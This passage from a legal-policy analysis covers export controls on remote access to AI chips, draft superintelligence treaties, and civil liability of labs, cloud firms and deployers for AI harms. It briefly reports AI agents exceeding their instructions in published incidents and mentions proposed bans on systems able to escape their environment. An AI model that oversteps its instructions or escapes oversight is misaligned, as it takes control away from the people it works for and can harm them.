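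An Illinois auditor can still be liable under other law, which the act leaves in place. The lab could sue for breach of contract if the work was poor, but a lab that received an undeservedly good report has little reason to sue. Investors who relied on the published summary might claim negligent misrepresentation. American courts often restrict such claims to people the auditor knew would rely on its work, so an auditor could limit its exposure by stating in the report who it is for.

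## Supplying computing power and technical assistance, 2022–2026

Unlike a tester, who sees the model, the cloud firm in the running case may know only that a customer is using thousands of chips. The EU AI Act and the three state frontier-model laws give the firm no duties for the lab's training run. SB 1047 would have set rules for operators of computing clusters, but Newsom vetoed it. The American rules that come closest to regulating a compute provider are export controls, which restrict what may reach certain foreign countries and buyers.

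### Why renting chips was not an export

Export law developed around goods that cross borders. A company that ships chips to Beijing exports them. If it instead keeps the chips in a Malaysian data centre and lets a customer in Beijing use them remotely, the chips stay in Malaysia while the customer's data and the results cross the border.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover such a service and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

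The question became much more important in October 2022, when the Bureau began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips but could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips. An October 2023 rule required licences for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly include or exclude renting.

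Four American measures have dealt with services of this kind.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it covers | Knowledge required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Support" clause, 15 CFR 744.6 | US persons | Services and other help for weapons of mass destruction, missiles or certain countries' military intelligence | That the help may assist or benefit such a use | In force |
| Customer-check proposal, January 2024 | US cloud firms and their foreign resellers | Identifying foreign customers and reporting their large training runs | None for identity checks; reports cover known training | Never made final, on the public record |
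| Guidance on training, May 2025 | Chip exporters, data centres and US persons | Chips or help for training models for Chinese and other restricted parties | That the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Guidance on existing rules |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Whoever exports, transfers or holds the chips | Chips in foreign data centres that supply restricted companies with computing above a set amount | Awareness of a high probability is enough; sometimes presumed | In force since 19 November |

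### "Support" by US persons

The support clause regulates the person who helps, so it applies even if nobody exports anything. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End Use and End User Controls* (2021) clarified that the restrictions cover their activities even when the items involved are not subject to export controls.

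*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR) defines support to include "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed use or user. Its examples include storing, selling, servicing and financing. Renting out computing power is a service, so an American cloud firm needed a licence before it knowingly rented chips to Chinese military intelligence, even while renting chips did not count as an export.

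Because the test uses the words "know" and "may", the firm must know about the connection but need not know that its help will make any difference. If it knew that a customer's only business was designing missiles for a listed country, it could hardly defend itself by saying that the rented chips might have sat idle. The size of the contribution matters later, when the firm applies for a licence. The Bureau denies applications for weapons-related support that would make a "material contribution", and applies a presumption of denial to those for military intelligence.

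The part of the same regulation that covers advanced chip factories in China defines the covered activities much more narrowly. It applies to people who authorise shipments, deliver items or service them, and it excludes clerical work such as preparing financial documents. The weapons clause has no such exclusion, and its examples include financing and freight forwarding. An employee who only handled the paperwork for a chip factory's equipment would therefore need no licence, but might need one to do the same work for a missile programme.

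### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

Unlike the support clause, the January 2024 proposal would have required cloud firms to find out who their customers are. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), American firms that rent out servers, storage and networking would have had to verify foreign customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks and report transactions that could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

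The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* explains that the identity checks were meant partly to help police request records. The checks did not require any suspicion of the customer. Because a firm cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, in practice Americans would also have had to answer questions.

Under the proposal, the cloud firm in the running case would have had to report a Canadian lab's training run if the model met the technical conditions, however harmless the lab's plans, but it would not have had to report an American lab's. The proposal left those conditions to later rules that the department could update as technology changed, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. The department also asked which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was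 training such a model.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on which the reporting duty relied, but the identity checks relied on a separate order from 2021. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) made customer checks a condition of certain chip sales to China. The recipient must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.

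### The May 2025 guidance on training

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applied the older weapons controls to AI training. It warned that a company might need a licence to send chips to a data centre, or to change the use of chips already there, if the company knew the chips would be used to train a model for a Chinese party. A US person might also need a licence to provide any service that could assist such training.

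The opening sentence limits all this to cases where the party knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Renting chips to a Chinese retailer for a shopping assistant would not qualify. But the sentence on US persons, read alone, seems to cover any training for a Chinese company, so a cautious firm might well have refused the retailer too.

The guidance mentions only training, which it defines as feeding data into a model and using the results to improve it. An American firm that ran a finished model for Chinese military intelligence would still breach the support clause, because that clause covers any service. The Bureau also warned that it could add foreign companies that trained such models to its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. The list restricts access to American technology.

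### How the November 2026 rule counts computing power

The newest rule, unlike earlier ones, does not depend on a military purpose. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The Bureau justified it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop companies getting around limits on physical shipments.

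The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents many of them to a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer", so the operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in place.

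The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The Bureau calculates this for each chip and adds up the results:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 of these chips together exceed the limit, as do 334 of the newer B200s.

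At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is a theoretical 1.5×10^18 operations per second. Chips running constantly at that speed would need 77 days to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than six years to reach the lab's 3×10^26, and real training is slower. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than the lab. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and compares it with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, which was never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

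Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between connected data centres that work as one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that it is less clear whether they must add up the capacity rented by separate customers. Three unrelated Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each would be well below the limit individually, but their combined total would exceed it.

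The limit applies to computing supplied "to or for" restricted companies, and the preamble interprets "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), "for" includes serving an unrestricted customer that trains models for a Chinese company, participates in training them or provides models to it. "Participating in the training" could cover a Singapore firm that only generates training data. "Providing" models could cover a Singapore chatbot company with one Chinese subscriber. A sensible reading would count only the computing used for that subscriber, but the data centre serving the chatbot company would struggle to measure it. The preamble calls the models "SI models", for "super intelligence", because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence", but they include ordinary AI models.

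Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. An exception covers computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter reports it. A Chinese shop could use rented chips to rank shoes, but would lose the exception if it also used them to write the product descriptions.

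### Past rentals and American data centres

The Bureau also reinterpreted the 2023 phrase "for an entity", and now maintains that it always covered chips sent to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. This older control and the new one can each apply where the other does not. A data centre with 500 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese company is below the new limit but above half, while one with 10,000 that rents out 800 is above the new limit but far below half.

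The Bureau wants companies to report themselves if they broke the older rule as the Bureau now reads it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past rentals contestable. Those claims look weak, given the 2009 opinion and the years in which the Bureau did not publicly apply this reading.

WilmerHale raises a broader doubt about the Bureau's authority. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expressly let it control cloud access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The government can reply that the new rule regulates chips and their uses, which existing law already covers. That argument is stronger for a new shipment of chips than for a contract to rent chips that a foreign company already owns.

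The new rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips have not left the country, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, although the support clause would still apply. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia operator to identify that customer.

Foreign data centres that already supplied significant computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The deadline clause does not define "significant", though it probably means above the 12 million limit. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January, but it applies in the meantime.

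### China's draft controls

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under the draft, a Chinese lab would need permission to install a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but not to let customers in Singapore use the same model on servers in Hangzhou.

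China's draft therefore keeps the distinction that the United States has partly abandoned. The two governments have different concerns. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it after relations worsen, while one that only sends it questions depends on the supplier. The American government worries about what the customer does with the computing power, so the location of the chips matters less.

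The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

### Assistance "in any way"

Arms treaties use even broader language. Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. Read literally, this could cover selling electricity to a laboratory. The convention binds states, which must pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies under their jurisdiction.

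Part of the limit comes from the definition of the weapon. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if its owner intends it for permitted purposes and holds types and amounts that fit those purposes. Someone who sells chlorine to a waterworks is therefore not assisting a prohibited act. National law can add a mental element. The American statute keeps the words "in any way" but punishes only people who act "knowingly". Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp's 1994 commentary on the convention counts money, scientific know-how and specialised staff as forms of assistance, but describes the recipient as someone resolved to carry out a prohibited activity.

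Some lawyers also draw on the general law of state responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state shares responsibility for another state's wrongful act only if it helps while knowing the circumstances. According to the commission's commentary, the help must also contribute significantly to the act. Others reply that the drafters of a particular treaty chose the words "in any way" because they wanted a stricter rule.

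States have narrowed similar clauses when a broad reading would have interfered with their alliances. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 uses almost the same words. Australia declared on ratifying it that "assist" meant "actual and direct physical participation" and did not include guarding an ally's soldiers while they laid mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 itself allows members to take part in military operations with countries that might use the weapons.

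Financing has been harder to classify. In 2009 the British government interpreted the cluster munitions treaty's ban on assistance as covering direct financing of production but not indirect financing, such as a general loan to a company that also made the weapons. Belgium had already banned investment in producers, and Human Rights Watch argued that investment was a form of assistance. Britain's distinction would be fairly easy to apply to a cloud firm, since renting out chips for a banned training run would count as assistance but hosting the same customer's payroll would not.

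### Draft agreements to prevent superintelligence

Several groups have drafted or outlined agreements to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than humans. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

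The institute's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The lab's run is 300 times the first limit. The software firm's fine-tuning is 60 times the second, so the firm would itself break the ban, although the frontier-model laws probably do not cover that fine-tuning.

The draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A mathematician could break this rule without using a large computer by finding a much cheaper way to train models. An engineer might do the same by working out how to spread a training run over hundreds of small sites that inspectors would miss.

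The agreement would cover chip suppliers regardless of what their customers intended. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and members would track new chips and control their sale. The limit in the November 2026 rule is about 47 times higher, and whether that rule applies depends on who the customers are.

Earlier proposals drew the line elsewhere:

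- In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision is a worldwide cap on the computing used to develop an AI system. It aims chiefly at the developer.
- The *Multinational AGI Consortium* proposal of the same year, by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, would let one international institution develop advanced AI and ban everyone else from doing so. A compute provider would have to know whether its customer was that institution. The paper leaves aside the rules needed to enforce the ban.
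- *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and others published in 2024, would ban superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environment.

A compute provider can measure computing power and check a customer's name, but it has no good way to tell whether a model on its chips can improve other models. A ban based on what a model can do would therefore be hard to extend to suppliers. If an agreement simply forbade helping with superintelligence "in any way", it would need limits like those that states have worked out for weapons. It could not use the easiest limit in the chemical treaty, because many of the same chips and skills are used for both permitted and forbidden AI.

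### What the cloud firm knows about its customer

In the original case, an American lab trains its model in an American data centre, so the November rule does not apply. Suppose instead that an American cloud firm rents 2,000 H100s from its data centre in Malaysia to a software company in Singapore. Those chips have a combined TPP of nearly 32 million.

| What the cloud firm knows | Support clause | November 2026 rule | The institute's draft |
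|---|---|---|---|
| After proper checks, nothing suggests a restricted customer | No licence | No licence | Monitored facility |
| The customer is training a model for a Chinese retailer | No licence | Licence | Monitored facility |
| The model is for Chinese military intelligence | Licence, probably refused | Licence | Monitored facility |
| The same, but with only 100 chips | Licence, probably refused | No licence, if this is the only restricted use | Monitored facility |

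The support clause depends on purpose, so 100 chips are enough to trigger it. The November rule depends on the amount of computing and who benefits from it, so an innocent purpose does not exempt the firm unless the recommender exception applies. Under the institute's draft, the firm's basic duty is the same whatever it knows. Monitoring would have to be close, because 2,000 H100s at full theoretical speed could pass 10^24 operations in three days.

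The first row does not cover a firm that deliberately asks no questions, because awareness of a high probability already counts as knowledge. The May 2025 guidance also warned companies not to "self-blind". If the customer had no website, paid through a third party and wanted Chinese-language support around the clock, the firm would be unwise to continue without asking who was paying for the model. Whether an injured person could also sue the firm depends on the courts' tests for aiding a wrong.

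### Whether compute providers should have duties

The main argument for such duties is that large training runs are hard to hide from whoever owns the chips. If each H100 delivers 4×10^14 useful operations per second, the lab's run needs about 87,000 of them for 100 days. Very few customers rent on that scale. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers check their customers, arguing that this could give a government warning of a powerful model during its development. A provider can also cut a customer off, while a company that sells its chips loses control of them.

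But the provider can tell how much computing a customer uses much more easily than what it is used for. Running a popular chatbot can keep as many chips busy as training a model. To find out what a model is for, the provider might have to read the customer's code and data, which may include trade secrets or medical records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) suggested that providers could learn a good deal from information they already hold, such as billing records and patterns of hardware use. Relying on such information would protect privacy fairly well if providers only had to identify customers and record very large uses, but it would not show whether a customer in Singapore was working for someone in China.

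The November rule calls for that further information, which is expensive to collect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need new contracts with their customers, who may need new terms with their own customers. Chip sellers will also learn more about their customers' business than those customers may want. A large cloud firm can spread the cost of lawyers and software over thousands of accounts, but a small data centre may find it cheaper to refuse all customers with complicated ownership structures, including some with no connection to China.

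Customers can also split their work among providers. One that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers would have 3,500 chips, while each provider's share would stay below 12 million TPP. Training one model across five sites is slower and more difficult, but the customer could run smaller experiments at each site without that problem. A shared register of large customers would reveal the splitting, but it would also give a government or an industry body a list of who is building what.

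Some of the largest developers do not rent computing power. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so requiring companies that rent out chips to report on their customers would give a government no information about Google's training. If a lab that rents chips bought its own instead, the cloud firm's reports on it would stop, and a regulator would have to get the same information from the lab.

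## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, 2023–2026

Fines under the AI Act or California's SB 53 go to public authorities, so a person who wants compensation has to bring a civil claim. Courts decide most such claims by looking at what the defendant did and knew, and at how closely its conduct was connected to the harm.

The legal routes open to a person also depend on the kind of harm. The loan applicant in the running case loses money, or perhaps a home she wanted to buy. Suppose the software firm also sells a medicine app, built on the lab's model and run on the cloud firm's computers, and a user is injured after the app tells them to take ten times the right dose. Because the injury is physical, the user has legal routes that are mostly closed to the applicant.

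### Negligence and defective products

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer sued for negligence could have foreseen a harm even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its model would do, because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a firm that deploys one should expect that sort of failure. Similarly, the lab and the software firm could both foresee that a medicine app might give a wrong dose, even if they could not foresee the sentence that caused the harm. The injured user would still have to show that the companies took too little care, since foreseeable accidents can happen even when a company is careful.

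The loan applicant has a harder case. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss when the two sides have no contract or other special relationship, and she has never dealt with the lab. She has a better claim under discrimination law.

Product liability focuses on the condition of the product, so an injured person can sometimes win without proving carelessness. It can also extend to the maker of a component. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American product law, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker "substantially participates" in building it into the finished product and that integration makes the product defective. A lab that only sold access to its model could argue that someone else designed the app. That defence would be weaker if the lab's engineers had helped write the app's dosage instructions.

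The mother who sued Character.AI over her son's suicide also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology and cloud computing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product for the purposes of her design claims, and let her proceed against Google both as a component maker and for aiding Character.AI. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google's help was enough to make it liable. The ruling shows that a compute provider cannot rely on a court to dismiss such a claim at the outset, particularly if the provider also helped to develop the technology.

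### Software vendors as agents

A business is generally responsible for what its agents do on its behalf. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be an agent in this sense, so the business that uses it is usually responsible for the results. Blycha and colleagues note that in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

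A software vendor can be an agent too. In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a case proceed on the claim that Workday, which sells AI screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. American employment law makes an employer's agents liable for discrimination, so the vendor could be liable without being the employer. The judge relied on the allegation that employers had handed the task of rejecting candidates to the software. Selling a spreadsheet that employers used to sort applications would not have made the vendor their agent. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

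Lending law supports a similar argument against the software firm. Under the federal regulation on equal credit opportunity, creditors include a person who "regularly participates in a credit decision". The software firm seems to participate if it sets the cut-off score and its system rejects applicants automatically. It looks more like a toolmaker if the bank chooses the cut-off and bank staff make the decisions. The lab, which never sees a loan file, has a stronger defence than either the software firm or the bank.

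### The test for aiding someone else's wrong

A supplier can also be liable for helping a wrongdoer. The leading modern statement of the common-law test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it.

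The Court worked from an older decision, *Halberstam v. Welch*, in which a woman kept the books for a burglar's business for years and was liable for a murder that he committed during a burglary. That decision requires three things:

- The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
- The defendant was generally aware of its role in an illegal or wrongful activity.
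- The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

Courts consider six factors when deciding whether assistance was substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, its relationship to the wrongdoer, its state of mind and how long the help lasted. They weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other.

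The family's claim met the first two requirements but failed the third. ISIS used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, and the family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on them. The Court unanimously found that the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. Their recommendation algorithms did not change this, because they matched any content with users likely to want it. The Court treated the complaint as mostly about inaction, which requires especially strong evidence of both help and knowledge.

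The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* disputes that description. It argues that hosting a customer's content is a continuing act because the company keeps providing the service. The argument has some force for a cloud firm, whose machines constantly carry out customers' instructions. But calling the service an act would not by itself show that the firm meant to help with a particular crime, so many claims would still fail.

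### Knowledge is not enough in copyright law

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* on 25 March 2026 made American copyright law more favourable to suppliers. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices of apparent piracy, each tied to a specific connection. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. At trial, a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

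All nine justices agreed to overturn the remaining finding of liability. Seven of them joined an opinion that limits contributory infringement, one form of liability for other people's copying, to a supplier that intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The supplier actively encouraged infringement, for example by advertising its software as a tool for piracy.
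- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

A provider is not liable merely because it knows that a customer will infringe and fails to stop it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected that the two routes to liability were too narrow. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who announced that his previous provider had cut him off for piracy.

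She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting liability available in copyright cases. That doctrine sometimes lets a court infer intent from knowledge. Someone who gives a gun to a person he is certain will shoot somebody can be liable even if he hopes nobody gets hurt. But general awareness of wrongdoing is not enough. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers because Mexico had not identified specific unlawful sales that the makers had helped, although the makers knew some dealers sold illegally.

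In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the Court's decision to make it harder to hold AI companies responsible when their users infringe copyright. The decision does not protect a company against claims about its own copying, such as a claim that it unlawfully copied books to train a model.

### The cloud firm and the lab under these tests

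No court has ruled on the running example, so this is analysis. Suppose one customer of the cloud firm runs an AI service that makes pirated copies of films, and another uses an AI model to send messages that trick people into revealing their bank passwords.

| What the cloud firm does | Claim by the film studio | Claim by a fraud victim |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips on standard terms, knowing that some customers probably break the law | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
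| Keeps renting to the customer after receiving detailed complaints about it | Probably fails, because knowledge is not enough | Uncertain, and stronger if fraud is the customer's only business |
| Adapts its service to help the customer evade detection | May succeed | Likely to succeed |

The amount and duration of the cloud firm's help would count against it in the fraud case, because the customer might be unable to run the model without the chips. But most cloud customers depend on their provider in a similar way. The firm's best defence is its ordinary commercial relationship with the customer, and it would lose much of that defence if it gave the customer special treatment. State courts apply their own tort law and need not follow *Taamneh* in every detail.

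A fraud victim must normally show conscious participation in the wrong, which is harder to prove than the knowledge that American export controls require.

The lab is more exposed to liability than the cloud firm if the fraudster uses the lab's model over the internet. An internet provider carries a message that someone else wrote, whereas the lab's model writes the message, and the lab may be able to see the request. The lab would argue that its model responds to millions of lawful requests in the same way, as the platforms' algorithms did in *Taamneh*. That argument is much less convincing once the lab's staff have identified the account as fraudulent and decided to keep it for the revenue.

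This could discourage a lab from looking for misuse, since the evidence it collects could later help a victim. A lab that never looks also takes a legal risk, because a court might find that a reasonable company would have checked. If the lab had published the model's weights, it could not have seen or stopped the fraud, and a claim that it knowingly helped a particular fraudster would be very weak.

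The film studio would have little chance against the lab under *Cox*. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, so the studio would need evidence that the lab encouraged piracy. The software firm would be at greater risk of liability if it sold a version whose only practical use was to reproduce the studio's films.

### The EU's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. It was originally due to apply to products supplied after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that a correction moved the date a day earlier, so the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

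Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December. By June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so in a country that missed the deadline, the user of the medicine app might have to rely on the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

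Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. They cannot claim for financial loss or discrimination alone, so the loan applicant cannot use the directive even if the credit system was faulty.

| Term | Meaning | In the medicine-app case |
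|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whoever develops or produces a product, has it designed or made, or presents it under its own name | The software firm, for the app |
| Component | A physical or digital item, or a related service, that forms part of a product or connects to it | Probably the lab's model |
| Related service | A digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions | Possibly the cloud firm's hosting |
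| Substantial modification | A change that product-safety rules treat as substantial. Where they set no threshold, an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type that also alters or raises the risk | A clinic retrains the app to advise on a more dangerous drug |

DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble counts software developers, including developers of AI systems, as manufacturers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. The rule resembles Article 25 of the AI Act, except that the new manufacturer may have to compensate an injured person. The clinic would have a defence if the harm came from a part of the app it had not changed.

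### Whether model access and hosting qualify

The directive's preamble treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The lab is therefore unlikely to fall outside the directive just because it kept the model on its own computers and sold access. The model would be a component of the app, and the lab would be liable if the software firm had agreed to the model's integration and a defect in the model made the app defective.

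The lab has two better arguments, because a component maker is not liable when the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. If the lab had warned against using its model for dosage, it could blame the software firm for not adding an independent check.

The defendant could also argue that a wrong dose is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The user would reply that her claim concerns the software that produced the advice. This reply seems stronger for an app that calculates doses than for a general chatbot asked about medicine.

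It is less clear whether the directive covers hosting. Under the 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the directive should not cover services as such, except digital services that affect a product's safety as much as its parts do, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Read literally, the definition of a related service fits hosting, because the app stops working without it.

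The cloud firm would argue that ordinary hosting is more like internet access, which the final preamble excludes even though it is essential to many products, than like traffic data. In the overdose case, it has a simpler defence, because its computers ran the model correctly and did not cause the error. Hosting would matter more if a failure at the cloud firm mixed up two patients' records. The chips that the cloud firm rented for the original training run are not part of the app.

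### Free software and several defendants

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model for free and a software firm builds it into a medicine app, the firm is liable for defects in the model, but the university is not. A company that gave away its model's weights to attract paying cloud customers would have difficulty claiming the same protection, because it supplies the weights as part of its business.

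When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If the user lost €100,000, she could collect all of it from the lab, leaving the lab to recover a share from the software firm. This protects her if the software firm has no money. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that a product's manufacturer may agree by contract not to seek repayment from a micro or small firm that made a software component. The agreement does not reduce what the injured person can claim.

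Responsibility can also continue after the sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose later, but not if the cause was an update, a missing update or a related service within its control. If the lab replaced its model and the app began to give wrong doses, the software firm could not defend itself by proving that the app had worked when it was sold.

For harms outside the directive, such as the applicant's refused loan, EU claimants depend mainly on national law and separate rules against discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed another directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

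### Colorado divides the blame

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It covered systems that made a "consequential decision", for example about a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making one. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which removed the general duty of care.

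The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. According to National Law Review, it applies to computational tools whether or not they contain a frontier model or a language model. A developer must give deployers information about its technology. A deployer must keep records, make disclosures and let people who receive an adverse decision exercise certain rights, including correction and human review.

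In the running case, the bank is the deployer and the software firm is the most obvious developer. Whether the law applies depends on how the bank uses the system:

- If the system rejects applicants automatically, it plainly influences the decision.
- If a loan officer sees the score and nearly always follows it, the influence is probably material, even though a person signs the letter.
- If the officer reads only an AI summary of the applicant's payslips, the answer is uncertain, because a summary that leaves out half of her income could change the result without recommending anything.

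The Colorado law does not let individuals sue over a missing notice or record; only the state Attorney General can enforce those requirements. The law also sets out how a court may allocate fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws when covered technology materially influenced the decision.

Suppose the applicant wins $40,000 and the court assigns 75% of the fault to the bank and 25% to the software firm. If each pays only its own share, as is the general rule in Colorado negligence cases, she collects $30,000 from the bank and $10,000 from the software firm. She loses the $10,000 if the software firm is bankrupt. The EU's directive on defective products lets a claimant collect the full amount from one defendant, but it would not cover her kind of loss.

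The split would depend heavily on what the parties told each other. The software firm's share should shrink if the bank ignored the firm's warning that scores were unreliable for self-employed people. National Law Review therefore expects documentation and contracts to be central to compliance.

On 11 August 2026 the Attorney General proposed detailed rules for disclosure, correction and human review. They would place requirements on developers, deployers and the businesses between them in the supply chain. The businesses in between could include a reseller, or the software firm if a court regarded the lab as the developer of the underlying technology. The proposal was not binding, and its wording could still change.

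Colorado is one of several states regulating automated decisions. Connecticut's new AI law, SB 5, sets rules for automated employment decisions and duties for frontier developers. California will require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions.

### Liability bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause. Under the bill, a developer is roughly anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer is someone who uses or operates one. Neither definition sets a minimum for computing power or revenue.

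A developer could be liable for a careless design or an inadequate warning, among other things. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it caused harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. The software firm would be a developer. The bank would normally be a deployer, but could be liable as a developer if it retrained the credit system without the software firm's approval and this caused wrongful rejections. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it would help the loan applicant where the EU directive does not. The cloud firm fits neither definition if it only supplies chips.

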